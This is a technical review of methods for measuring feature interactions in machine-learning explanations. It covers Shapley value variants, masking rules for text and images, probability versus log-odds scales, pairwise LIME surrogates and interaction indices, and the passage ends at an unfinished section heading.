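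*True to the Model or True to the Data?* argues that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the application, and supports this with two experiments. In the first, the researchers trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time. The marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster than the conditional one. But the test is biased towards the marginal ranking, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly the change from setting that feature to its average.

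The second experiment used gene activity in leukaemia patients. The researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a lasso, a linear regression that gives most features a weight of zero. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it shared credit among correlated genes, including some that the lasso had dropped. Part of this advantage came from the choice of a lasso, since an elastic net, a related regression that spreads weight over correlated features, did some of this sharing by itself.

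Credit for an unused feature can also be informative. In a third dataset, on mortality, the conditional rule assigned credit to body mass index even though the model did not use it. The researchers suggest that such scores could reveal when a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute that its developers left out.

All of these experiments used linear models and single-feature scores. In a linear model, every pairwise score under the conditional rule comes from correlation, so the argument for sharing credit among correlated features does not apply to interactions. To find out whether the model combines two features, an analyst should use the marginal rule or a fixed baseline. The conditional rule instead measures whether knowing both values changes the expected prediction by more or less than the sum of the changes from knowing each value alone.

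*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) makes a similar distinction, recommending the marginal rule for explaining a model and the conditional rule for explaining the wider system it operates in. It adds a third option for causal questions, in which setting one feature also changes the features it causes. This option requires at least a partial causal ordering of the features. Confusingly, the paper reserves "interventional" for this option.

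The choice is often a software default. Recent versions of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree-based models, apply the marginal rule, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). The conditional rule is also harder to apply, because the analyst must first estimate how the features depend on one another. In simulations with linear models, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* found that the estimates converged more slowly as the correlation increased.

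### Removing words and image regions

Text and images rarely have a natural average value, so analysts use other rules for removing a feature. The simplest for text is to delete the word. They can also replace it with a mask symbol or block the model's attention to it, which leaves the word in place but stops other positions from using it. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) compares six rules for models that take both images and text. These include blocking attention, replacing a token's internal representation with an average or a padding symbol, filling image regions with black or grey, and blurring them. Blocking attention is the paper's preferred rule, partly because black pixels still carry information.

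A mask symbol works best in models that have learned what it means. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that a model trained to fill in masked tokens learns to treat the symbol as an absence of information. Models trained only to predict the next token have no mask symbol.

Delaunay's results suggest that the way words are removed matters. He had a small next-token model classify sentence pairs, removed the words that one method ranked highest, and measured the average fall in the probability of the original answer. The probability fell by 0.66 when he deleted the words and by 0.60 when he replaced them with a mask symbol. When he removed words in random order instead, it fell by 0.20 with deletion and 0.30 with the symbol. The symbol probably caused the larger fall for random words because it is unfamiliar and disturbs the model whichever word it replaces. If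 the first symbol does most of this damage and a second adds little, unrelated words will appear to interact.

In one study, the choice between masking and omission would have reversed the main finding. In *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026) took 325 claims from student essays, each supported by two premises. They measured how much each premise alone, and both together, helped the language model Llama 3.2-3B predict the claim. They defined synergy as the gain from both premises minus the gain from the more helpful one.

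| Average, in bits per token | Missing premise omitted | Attention to premise blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from first premise | 0.84 | 6.68 |
| Gain from second premise | 0.82 | 6.51 |
| Gain from both | 1.34 | 6.74 |
| Synergy | +0.32 | −0.09 |

The sign of the synergy differed between the two methods for 59% of the claims in the essays. Goodall and colleagues explain that a blocked premise still takes up space in the text. This changes the positions of the claim's tokens, which the model also uses, and it inflated all three gains by 5.4 to 5.8 bits.

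Most of this inflation cancels in Goodall and colleagues' measure of synergy, which subtracts one gain from another, but it does not cancel in the second difference, which subtracts both single gains from the joint gain. Based on the averages in the table, the second difference is about −0.3 with omission and −6.4 with blocked attention. By this measure, the premises overlap more than they reinforce each other, even where the reported synergy is positive.

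Blocking attention is sometimes a better rule than omission. Goodall and colleagues blocked attention when they studied conversations, because omitting one speaker's messages would have changed the positions and internal representations of all the messages that followed. They argue that the inflation cannot arise there, since the sequences they compare have the same length.

### Probability or log-odds

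Many classifiers add up evidence and convert the total into a probability. The total is often the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5, 2 to about 0.88 and 4 to about 0.98. The conversion is steep in the middle and flattens toward both ends, so pieces of evidence that only add in log-odds can appear to interact in probability.

Suppose that two cues each add 2 to the log-odds, whether or not the other is present:

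| Log-odds with neither cue | Probability with neither, one and both | Second difference in probability | Second difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.88, 0.98 | −0.28 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| −4 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.50 | +0.28 | 0 |

From a start of 0, the cues look redundant because after the first, the second can raise the probability only a little. From −4, they look synergistic because the first cue only brings the probability to the point where it starts to rise quickly. The effect is stronger if the analyst records only the final decision, with a cut-off at 0.5. From −1, either cue is enough for a positive decision, so the model behaves like OR. From −3, a positive decision requires both cues, so the model behaves like AND.

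Single-feature scores also depend on the output scale. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows that when evidence adds up linearly, a feature's Shapley value depends on the values of all the other features if the output is a probability, but on none of them if it is in log-odds.

Log-odds are not a neutral scale either. If two cues each add 0.2 to a probability that starts at 0.1, the second difference is 0 in probability and about −0.5 in log-odds. But some interactions keep their sign on any scale that preserves the order of the outputs. In the review example with "funny" absent, adding "not" raises the output from −3 to 2 if "bad" is present and lowers it from 0 to −1 if "bad" is absent. On any such scale the first effect stays positive and the second stays negative, so the interaction stays positive.

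Probability suits questions about a risk threshold or a decision, while log-odds suit questions about how the model combines evidence. Qin and colleagues use the log-odds of the correct next token. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) extends this to whole answers by converting the geometric mean of the token probabilities to log-odds. For a question with more than two options, Delaunay uses the log-odds of the predicted option against all the others combined.

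### A test with planted rules

Delaunay compared the two scales on rules he had planted, so he knew which words should interact. He used small language models that return a probability for each allowed answer without generating text. The inputs were routine clinical notes containing code words such as "velvet" or "cobalt". For an OR rule, he instructed the model in the question to classify the patient as needing immediate care if at least one of two or three code words appeared. For an AND rule, two code words both had to appear.

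For each of six models, he explained the first six cases per rule in which the model had followed the instruction, which gave about 80 evaluations per rule. He ranked the words by their single-feature scores and queried the model on all 32 masks of the top five. He used the outputs to compute the Shapley interaction index, a weighted average of a pair's second differences over different contexts. A rule counted as recovered if the index identified the planted words and had the right sign, negative for OR and positive for AND.

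| Planted rule | Recovered in probability | Recovered in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| OR, two words | 87.7% | 97.5% |
| OR, three words | 82.5% | 96.3% |
| AND, two words | 100% | 91.1% |

Under the OR rules, a single code word usually pushed the probability close to 1. The index still had the correct sign in almost every case, but the planted pairs were hard to distinguish from unrelated ones on the probability scale. Log-odds stretched out the differences between probabilities near 1.

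Log-odds also stretched differences near 0, which hurt the recovery of AND rules. They become infinite at a probability of 0 or 1, so Delaunay kept the probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.9999. Even so, a change from 0.0001 to 0.01 is as large in log-odds as a change from 0.5 to 0.99. He attributes the missed AND rules to this kind of noise.

The evidence for log-odds is fairly narrow. The evaluations of the two-word OR rule used only 14 different notes, and those of the three-word rule used nine. Log-odds had no advantage on Qwen3.5-4B, a general-purpose model with equally extreme probabilities, and did not consistently improve single-feature scores on ordinary text.

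The study also examined only the five top-ranked words, so it could not have found an interaction involving any other word. This limit mattered little here, because KernelSHAP ranked the planted words at the top with a precision of 97% or more under the OR rules and about 96% under the AND rule. It would matter for an XOR rule, whose words can score zero and so miss the top five.

Delaunay also tried a simpler test with four queries: neither code word, each one alone, and both together, with the other candidate words left out. The second difference had the correct sign in 98% to 100% of cases. He ran this test on the planted pairs, so it shows that four queries can determine whether a known pair is redundant or synergistic, but not that they can find the pair.

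The result of such a test depends on which other features are present. When he instead started from the full text and removed words, he recovered only 20% of the three-word OR rules on the probability scale and 17.5% on the log-odds scale. With three code words present, removing any two leaves the third to trigger the rule, so the second difference is close to 0. An analyst who tests pairs only against the full input, as in the procedure described earlier, can therefore miss redundancy among three or more features.

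In a further experiment, Delaunay asked four language models to predict how one of the small models would respond to 55 notes, without showing them the planted rules. Given single-feature scores in log-odds, each was right 80% or 82% of the time. Adding the signs of the pairwise interactions raised accuracy from 80% to 98% for Gemma4-31B and from 80% to 96% for Nimble-9B, but barely changed it for the other two. For Gemma4-31B, signs computed in probability worked as well as signs computed in log-odds.

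Delaunay recommends running the four-query test first, then examining redundant pairs in log-odds and synergistic pairs in probability. This suits strict logical rules, whose interactions have the same sign on both scales, but it can mislead when evidence adds up. The two cues that start from log-odds of −4 would test as synergistic in probability, and examining them on that scale would then confirm an interaction that does not exist in log-odds. Converting the recorded outputs between scales requires no new queries, so an analyst can compute the interaction on both and state the scale if it appears on only one.

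## Fitting a local regression with pairwise terms

A pairwise surrogate is a linear regression with extra columns. LIME's regression has one column of mask values per feature, and the pairwise version adds a column for every pair of features. Each new column is the product of two single-feature columns, so it contains a 1 only for masks that keep both features. The surrogate's prediction for a mask $z$ is

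$$g(z) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i} \beta_i z_i + \sum_{i<j} \beta_{ij} z_i z_j.$$

The fit takes four steps:

1. Draw $n$ masks, query the black box on each one and collect the outputs in a vector $y$.
2. Build a matrix $Z$ with one row per mask. Each row contains a 1 for the intercept, the $d$ mask values and their $d(d-1)/2$ products.
3. Give each mask a weight, such as LIME's, and place the weights on the diagonal of a matrix $W$.
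4. Choose a ridge penalty $\lambda$ and compute

$$\hat\beta = (Z^\top W Z + \lambda D)^{-1} Z^\top W y.$$

$D$ is the identity matrix with a 0 in the intercept's place, so the penalty excludes the intercept. The fitted coefficients minimise the weighted squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared non-intercept coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau give the same formula without the penalty for linear LIME, and the pairwise version otherwise changes only the columns of $Z$. Some choices of weights make the pair coefficients equal to a named interaction index.

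In the review "Funny, not bad", the word "funny" always adds 2. Without it, the value function is $v = -1\cdot\text{not} - 3\cdot\text{bad} + 6\cdot\text{not}\cdot\text{bad}$, and $Z$ has four distinct rows:

| Words that remain | Intercept | not | bad | not × bad | $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| bad | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| not bad | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

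With no penalty, the empty text sets the intercept to 0, and the one-word texts give coefficients of −1 for "not" and −3 for "bad". The full phrase has an output of 2, so $-1 - 3 + \beta = 2$ and the product's coefficient $\beta$ is 6. Four coefficients fit four outputs exactly, so the weights don't affect the result as long as every mask has a positive weight.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) proves that the coefficients of such a regression are the surrogate's Möbius coefficients. Here they are also the black box's Möbius coefficients, because the surrogate fits perfectly. The two sets can differ if the surrogate omits terms needed to represent the black box.

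Adding the product column changes what the single-feature coefficients mean. The −1 for "not" is its effect when "bad" is absent, while its effect in the full phrase is $-1 + 6 = 5$. If the analyst subtracts a constant $c$ from both columns before multiplying them, the product's coefficient stays at 6 and the single coefficients become $-1+6c$ and $-3+6c$. Setting $c = 1$ gives 5 and 3, which are the effects of the two words in the full phrase.

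### The number of coefficients

A surrogate with all pairs has $1 + d + d(d-1)/2$ coefficients.

| Features | Linear surrogate | Surrogate with all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 56 |
| 100 | 101 | 5,051 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 500,501 |

With 100 features, LIME's default of 5,000 masks is too few to determine every coefficient, so infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the outputs equally well. A ridge penalty picks one by favouring small values, but it does not supply the missing information. With 1,000 features, $Z^\top W Z$ has about 250 billion entries and takes up two terabytes in double precision. An analyst has to restrict the set of pairs, for instance with a lasso, or use a different kind of surrogate.

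*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) uses regressions with all pairwise products and with polynomial terms. In one version, the mask values are additional inputs, but the study leaves out their products because the number of coefficients would grow too fast. It calls products of two features "first-order interactions", although other papers say a pair has order two.

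The ridge penalty has little effect on a linear surrogate at LIME's default settings. Garreau and von Luxburg compared no penalty, the default of 1 and a penalty of 1,000 on a linear model with 5,000 samples. The default made no visible difference, but the penalty of 1,000 pulled the coefficients towards zero.

The penalty shrinks pair coefficients more than single coefficients because product columns vary less. Suppose half the masks keep each word, all masks count equally and the analyst subtracts 0.5 from each column before multiplying. The penalty multiplies the single coefficients by $n/(n+4\lambda)$ and the pair coefficient by $n/(n+16\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the interaction of 6 shrinks by only 0.3% for 5,000 masks but falls to about 5.2 for 100 masks.

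### The effect of neighbourhood width

Without the product column, the slopes of "not" and "bad" depend on how often the masks keep each word. If the masks keep each word independently with probability $q$, the best linear approximation to the product of the two columns is $q\cdot\text{not} + q\cdot\text{bad} - q^2$, so the slopes are $-1+6q$ for "not" and $-3+6q$ for "bad".

| $q$ | Slope of "not" | Slope of "bad" | $R^2$ of linear fit |
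|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.4 | −2.4 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | −1.2 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 0.89 |

Without the product column, "bad" looks unfavourable at $q = 0.3$, irrelevant at 0.5 and favourable at 0.9. Each slope is a correct average over the masks, but the average changes with $q$ because $q$ sets how often "not" is present to reverse the effect of "bad". When the product column is included, the unpenalised fit returns coefficients of −1 for "not", −3 for "bad" and 6 for their product at every $q$ between 0 and 1.

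At $q = 0.9$, the linear surrogate fits well but predicts −4.86 for the empty text, whose true output is 0. This error barely affects the fit because only 1% of the masks remove both words. An analyst who tests the surrogate on masks from the same narrow neighbourhood will see a good score and miss the interaction.

Changing the width of LIME's kernel, the function that weights the samples, has the same effect as changing $q$. For tables, Garreau and von Luxburg show that the software multiplies a sample's weight by $r = e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}$ for each feature that leaves its bin, where $\nu$ is the width. With four bins per feature, the weights raise the probability of keeping a feature from 1/4 to an effective value of

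$$q = \frac{1}{1+3r}.$$

With a very wide kernel, $r$ is close to 1 and $q$ is close to 1/4. As the kernel narrows, $q$ rises towards 1. If "not" and "bad" were two table columns with the same joint effect, the slope of "bad" would be −1.5 with a very wide kernel, 0 at a width of about 0.67 and 1.3 at a width of 0.5. With 13 features, the software's default width makes $q$ about 0.26, so the kernel hardly changes the result.

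Garreau and von Luxburg observed a sign change of this kind. They trained a smooth regression model on a table of wine measurements and ran LIME 100 times at each of many widths, with 1,000 samples per run. One of the four coefficients they plotted changed sign as the width varied. At very narrow widths, all four fell to zero. The ridge penalty can explain this, because almost every sample then has a tiny weight and the penalty outweighs the data.

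In Mardaoui and Garreau's text example, the coefficient of "came" changed from negative at a kernel width of about 0.1 to positive above 0.2, close to the default of 0.25. A wider kernel gives more weight to texts with many words removed, so the direction of the change would be consistent with a word that raises the output on its own but raises it less, or not at all, when the other words are present. They did not fit product terms, so their experiment does not show which words, if any, interacted with "came".

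Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a wide kernel because the coefficients stabilize as the width grows. But in the "not bad" example, the coefficient for "bad" converges to −1.5, although the word adds 3 in the phrase being explained. *OptiLIME* (2020) treats width as a trade-off. In its tests, a wider kernel made explanations more stable between runs but lowered the surrogate's $R^2$. It explains the loss of fit with Taylor's theorem, since a tangent line approximates a smooth function less well further from the point of contact. Tuning the width can balance fit against stability, but the single coefficient for "bad" still represents two opposite effects.

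A neighbourhood can also be defined without using distance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes MAPLE, which weights real training points using the structure of a tree ensemble. The paper concludes that locality is a modelling assumption.

Pair coefficients can also depend on the width if the black box contains interactions among three features. Suppose a third word adds a term $m\cdot z_1z_2z_3$, which the pairwise surrogate leaves out. With independent masks, the fit adds $qm$ to the coefficient of each of the three pairs and subtracts $q^2m$ from each single coefficient. For $m = -4$ and $q = 0.5$, the coefficient of "not" with "bad" drops from 6 to 4. The other two pairs each get a coefficient of −2, even if they have no joint effect of their own. Refitting at several values of $q$ can reveal such terms, because the pair coefficients would stay the same if the model contained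 only single and pairwise terms.

### Numerical features

An analyst can also fit the surrogate to the values of numerical features without turning them into kept-or-removed indicators. The usual approach is to measure each value as a distance from the input being explained, $u_i = x_i - x_i^*$, and fit

$$g(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i u_i + \sum_i \gamma_i u_i^2 + \sum_{i<j}\beta_{ij}u_iu_j.$$

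For a smooth model and a small neighbourhood, $\beta_i$ approximates the model's slope in feature $i$, $\gamma_i$ is about half its curvature, and $\beta_{ij}$ is the rate at which the slope in one feature changes with the other.

Centring the features on the input makes the single-feature coefficients easier to interpret. For the model $f = x_1x_2$ at the input $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 2$, a regression on the raw values gives slopes of 0 and 0 and a product coefficient of 1, as if neither feature had an effect of its own. After centring, the slopes are 2 and 3, the actual effects per unit of a small change in each feature at that input. The product coefficient is still 1, but it depends on the features' units. Changing a length from metres to centimetres divides every product coefficient involving it by 100.

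The squared terms are there to prevent the fit from mistaking curvature for interaction. Suppose that $f = x_1^2$, so the model ignores the second feature, and that both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. An analyst fits an intercept, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$, but no squares. Because $x_1$ and $x_2$ tend to have similar values, their product resembles $x_1^2$. The covariance between $x_1^2$ and $x_1x_2$ is $2\rho$, and the variance of $x_1x_2$ is $1+\rho^2$. The two single-feature columns are uncorrelated with both, so the product's coefficient is

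$$\frac{2\rho}{1+\rho^2}.$$

At a correlation of 0.8, the product's coefficient is about 0.98, which suggests a strong interaction where none exists. The regression also explains 78% of the variance, so a test on new samples from the same distribution would not raise much suspicion. Adding the squared columns gives $x_1^2$ a coefficient of 1 and reduces the product's coefficient to 0.

Sampling the two features independently, as LIME's software for tabular data does, also removes the false interaction, but it makes some samples unrealistic. Binary masks avoid the problem because squaring a 0 or a 1 leaves it unchanged, so the linear term already captures any squared effect.

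For normally distributed features, squared terms are enough to remove this error, whatever the shape of a single feature's effect. With skewed features, a sharp bend or a cubic effect may still be partly attributed to the product terms. *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) therefore models the black box's slopes. In an additive model, the slope in one feature depends only on that feature's value. *SAILS* divides the feature's range into intervals and, within each one, fits a smooth additive model of the slope in terms of the other features. If the slope varies with another feature, the two features interact.

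Unlike a single coefficient for $x_1x_2$, the fitted curves also show the form of the interaction, including whether it is a product of one function of each feature. Heiß and colleagues found that the method works for pairs in simulations and on one real task, but is limited when features are strongly correlated or interact in larger groups.

### Mahé: detecting interactions with a neural network

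Product columns require the analyst to decide in advance which combinations to include. Tsang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Can I Trust You More?*, used a neural network to find the combinations first. Their method, Mahé, starts with samples around the input, much as LIME does, and then proceeds in three stages:

1. It trains a small neural network to predict the black box's outputs from the samples, with a penalty that pushes most of the network's weights towards zero.
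2. It looks for features with large weights into the same unit of the network's first layer. A unit can combine its inputs in a non-additive way, so these features are candidates for an interaction of any order.
3. It fits a linear surrogate, freezes its coefficients and trains further small networks on the remaining error, one for each of the top-ranked interactions. It stops adding interactions when the fit on separate validation samples no longer improves enough.

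One of their examples is the sentence "the film is really not so much bad as bland". The linear surrogate reached an $R^2$ of 0.621. Adding an interaction between "not" and "bad" raised this to 0.751, and adding one among "not", "bad" and "bland" raised it to 0.916. Including a fourth word, "film", raised it to 0.926. The three-word term improved the fit more than the pair did, so a surrogate limited to pairs might have given a distorted coefficient for "not" and "bad".

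Freezing the linear coefficients keeps the single-feature scores unchanged when interactions are added, but it changes what the interaction scores mean. In the two-word example, the linear fit leaves an error of $6(\text{not}-q)(\text{bad}-q)$. A network that learns this error perfectly gives "not bad" a score of $6(1-q)^2$, which is 1.5 at $q = 0.5$ and only 0.06 at $q = 0.9$. The second difference of the learned function is still 6, but the displayed score depends on the neighbourhood. A joint regression with a product column avoids this dependence.

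Tsang and colleagues tested Mahé on 40 inputs for each of three models, running it ten times per input. The table shows the average squared error on unseen samples, for the runs in which Mahé detected an interaction.

| Model | Linear surrogate | With one interaction | With all selected interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.101 | 0.056 | 0.024 |
| Protein binding to DNA | 0.0098 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
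| Image classification | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

These interactions could involve more than two features, so the gains do not measure what pairs contribute. In a separate test with 60 online workers and 40 sentences, a majority preferred the explanation with an interaction to the linear one for 65% of the sentences. The workers did not judge whether the explanations were accurate.

A further experiment gives better evidence that the interactions reflected how the sentiment model worked. Tsang and colleagues retrained the model slightly to reverse the sign of an interaction around one sentence. The interaction then had the opposite sign in almost all the other sentences they checked, while the model's accuracy fell by only 1.5% on average. They used this method to correct the model's apparent tendency to treat the combination of "too" and "bad" as favourable.

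They acknowledge that the neural network is not guaranteed to identify the right interactions. They also recommend tuning the neighbourhood width for each task, because a wide neighbourhood can produce interactions among too many features to be informative.

### From single explanations to recommender systems

In a 2020 paper, Tsang, Cheng and colleagues (*Feature Interaction Interpretability*) applied the same approach to models that predict whether a user will click on an advertisement. They explained 1,000 predictions separately and counted how often each interaction appeared. To decide quickly how many interactions to keep for each prediction, they added interactions to a regression as product terms until the fit stopped improving.

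On Avazu, a public dataset of 40 million advertising records, the most common interaction was between a device's internet address and the hour, which appeared in 525 of the 1,000 explanations. Tsang and colleagues suggest that the address identifies users, whose clicking habits depend on their time zone. In a similar count for a sentiment model, "never" and "fails" interacted in 36 of 40 sentences that contained both words, and "not" and "bad" did so in 25 of 40.

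They then added the most frequent combinations as new inputs to other click-prediction models and retrained them. On Criteo, another advertising dataset, this raised one model's AUC from 0.8079 to 0.8097. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random clicked advertisement above a random unclicked one. Researchers who use Criteo consider a gain of 0.001 worthwhile. On Avazu, the gains were 0.0003 or less, and one model did not improve.

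An interaction that helps a different model predict real clicks is unlikely to be only an artefact of the altered samples. But the new inputs also enlarged the models, by 5% to 17% on Criteo, and Tsang and colleagues did not compare these inputs with an equal number of randomly chosen feature combinations. They list false interactions caused by unrealistic samples as a problem for future work.

### Quadratic, additive and tree surrogates

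Other researchers changed the form of LIME's surrogate to fit the black box more closely. *QLIME* (Bramhall, Horn and colleagues, 2020) replaced LIME's linear relationships with quadratic ones. On data from a staffing company, this reduced the squared error by 3.8% for successful job placements and 2.9% for unsuccessful ones, a small gain on a single dataset. A better fit is not by itself evidence of an interaction, because the new surrogate may only capture curvature.

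Additive surrogates learn a curve for each feature. To include interactions, some also train a separate network for every pair of features, which becomes computationally demanding as the number of features grows. Konstantinov and Utkin (2021), in *Attention-like feature explanation for tabular data*, avoid this by multiplying the curves already learned for individual features. They train the system once on the whole dataset, so explaining a new input requires no further training of the networks. Crabbe, Zame and colleagues (2020), in *Learning outside the Black-Box*, approximate the entire model with an explicit formula. Its derivatives at any input would supply the linear, squared and product terms of a local surrogate.

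In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) used splines, which join straight segments at chosen points and can multiply segments from different features. They tested three kinds of black box on five datasets at six neighbourhood widths. On average, the splines' error was 65% lower than LIME's.

Part of this gain came from sampling. Shrestha and colleagues drew points directly from the neighbourhood, whereas LIME draws them widely and then gives distant ones less weight. LEMON, an earlier method that combines the same sampling with a linear surrogate, had a 47% lower error than LIME. The splines had a 32% lower error than LEMON, but they did not improve on it in every case. For a neural network trained on breast cancer data, at LIME's default width, the error was 0.287 with splines and 0.228 with LEMON. The comparison does not separate the contribution of product terms from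 that of nonlinear effects of single features.

Decision trees represent an interaction when one path from the root to a leaf tests two features. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) compared linear surrogates, ordinary trees and neural decision trees, which replace hard splits with gradual ones. The black box was always a neural network. The neural tree had a higher $R^2$ than the linear surrogate on seven of the eight datasets, as in the first two rows below.

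| Dataset | Linear | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames house prices | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

On the Ames data, the linear surrogate fit better than all the more flexible ones. Flexibility can also make explanations less repeatable. On images of handwritten digits, the average similarity between explanations from repeated runs was 0.98 for the linear surrogate and 0.82 for the neural tree. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that this variation may help uncover a more faithful explanation, but an analyst who runs the method once cannot tell whether the resulting explanation is right.

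### Reading interactions from boosted trees

Like Mahé, newer methods fit a flexible model to the outputs, but they use proxy models whose interactions they can calculate exactly. Thies and colleagues fit boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, to the black-box model's outputs on masked inputs. A mask reaches a leaf only if it keeps certain features and removes certain others, so each leaf can be written as a product of indicators for kept and removed features. Expanding these products gives the interactions.

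For the two-word review, a tree with one leaf per mask has leaf values of 0, −1, −3 and 2. The leaf for "not" without "bad" contributes $-1\cdot\text{not}\cdot(1-\text{bad})$, in which the product of the two words has a coefficient of +1. The leaf for "bad" without "not" adds 3 to that coefficient, and the leaf for both words adds 2. The total is 6, the same coefficient as in the regression with a product column.

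The calculation is exact for the trees, but the trees only approximate the black box. The method, ProxySHAP, can therefore add a correction estimated from the trees' errors. For pairs, Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly when there are fewer than 30 features, because with more features it can add more noise than it removes. Across 54 datasets of tables, text, images and graphs, ProxySHAP estimated interactions more accurately than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, previously the best methods.

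They also tested a linear regression with product columns as a simpler proxy and describe it as often competitive. It works well when there are few enough terms to fit reliably, and the interactions can be read directly from its coefficients. Trees work better when there are many features or when the black box contains interactions among more than two features, because they don't need a separate column for every combination.

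## Choosing which pairwise number to report

A pair of features has a second difference for every combination of the other features, so reporting one number for the pair requires a rule for combining them. Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, trained a small decision tree on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. One person they explain is married, with a capital gain of 6,021 and an education level of 13. The baseline is an unmarried person with no capital gain and an education level of 10. The tree gives these outputs:

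| Education level | Neither | Married only | Capital gain only | Both | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (baseline) | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| 13 (actual) | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Marriage and capital gain reinforce each other in both rows, but about twice as strongly when education is at its baseline. Both numbers correctly describe the tree. An interaction index averages them, and common indices differ in how much weight they give each context.

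### How the indices weight the contexts

Let $T$ be the set of other features that stay in place. For a pair, each index has the form

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} w(|T|)\,\Delta_{ij}v(T),$$

where the weights are never negative and add up to 1 over all contexts. One way to compare the weights is to imagine keeping each of the other features with probability $q$ and averaging the pair's second difference over the results. Each index corresponds to a different choice of $q$. Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, use the same idea, known as the multilinear extension, to turn sums over masks into integrals.

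| Index | Weight of a context with $t$ features | Equivalent choice of $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | 1 if $t=0$, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | $2\,t!\,(d-t-1)!/d!$ | Random, with density $2(1-q)$ |
| Banzhaf interaction | $1/2^{d-2}$ | 1/2 |
| Faith-Shap | $6\,(t+1)!\,(d-t-1)!/(d+1)!$ | Random, with density $6q(1-q)$ |
| Shapley interaction | $t!\,(d-t-2)!/(d-1)!$ | Random, all values equally likely |

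*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) describes both Shapley-based averages in terms of adding features in random order. For the Shapley interaction index, the analyst treats the pair as one feature, adds all features in random order, and takes the pair's second difference with the features added before it as context. For the Shapley-Taylor index, the two features are added separately, and the context is the set of features added before both of them. This context tends to be smaller, so the Shapley-Taylor index gives more weight to inputs with few features present.

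In the census example, the Banzhaf, Faith-Shap and Shapley interaction scores are all about 0.51, the Shapley-Taylor score is 0.56 and the Möbius coefficient is 0.68. Every index lies between a pair's smallest and largest second differences, so if the second difference has the same sign in every context, all the indices share that sign.

The Möbius expansion shows where the differences come from. Every index gives a pair full credit for its own coefficient, then adds a share of the coefficient of each larger set that contains the pair:

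| Index | Share from a set of 3 | From a set of 4 | From a set of $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1/3 | 1/6 | $2/(k(k-1))$ |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/2 | 1/4 | $1/2^{k-2}$ |
| Faith-Shap | 1/2 | 3/10 | $6/(k(k+1))$ |
| Shapley interaction | 1/2 | 1/3 | $1/(k-1)$ |

If a model has no terms above order two, all the indices give a pair the same score, because there are no effects of larger feature sets to share out. In *Shapley Regression for Rare Disease Diagnosis Support*, Alsaidi, Mahlaoui and colleagues (2026) build such a model to predict a rare immune disorder from single symptoms and pairs of symptoms. Its coefficients are themselves Shapley interaction indices. If a model also has three-feature terms, the indices in the last three rows of the table still agree. They differ only when at least four features act jointly.

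### The scores for single features

A pairwise explanation also needs a score for each single feature, and the methods differ more here than they do on pairs.

- The Möbius expansion and the Shapley-Taylor index both use $v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$, the feature's effect when nothing else is present.
- The Shapley interaction index comes with the ordinary Shapley value.
- The Banzhaf interaction index comes with the Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's effect over all contexts with equal weight.
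- k-SII keeps the pair scores of the Shapley interaction index but changes the single scores. With pairs as the highest order, the score of feature $i$ is $\phi_i - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} I_{ij}$, where $\phi_i$ is its Shapley value and $I_{ij}$ are its Shapley interaction scores.
- Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf take both single and pair scores from one regression.

The change in k-SII prevents double counting, because Shapley values already include the joint effects. Heidari and Rabusseau note that an analyst can compute k-SII directly from the Shapley interaction scores.

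### A model that needs all four features

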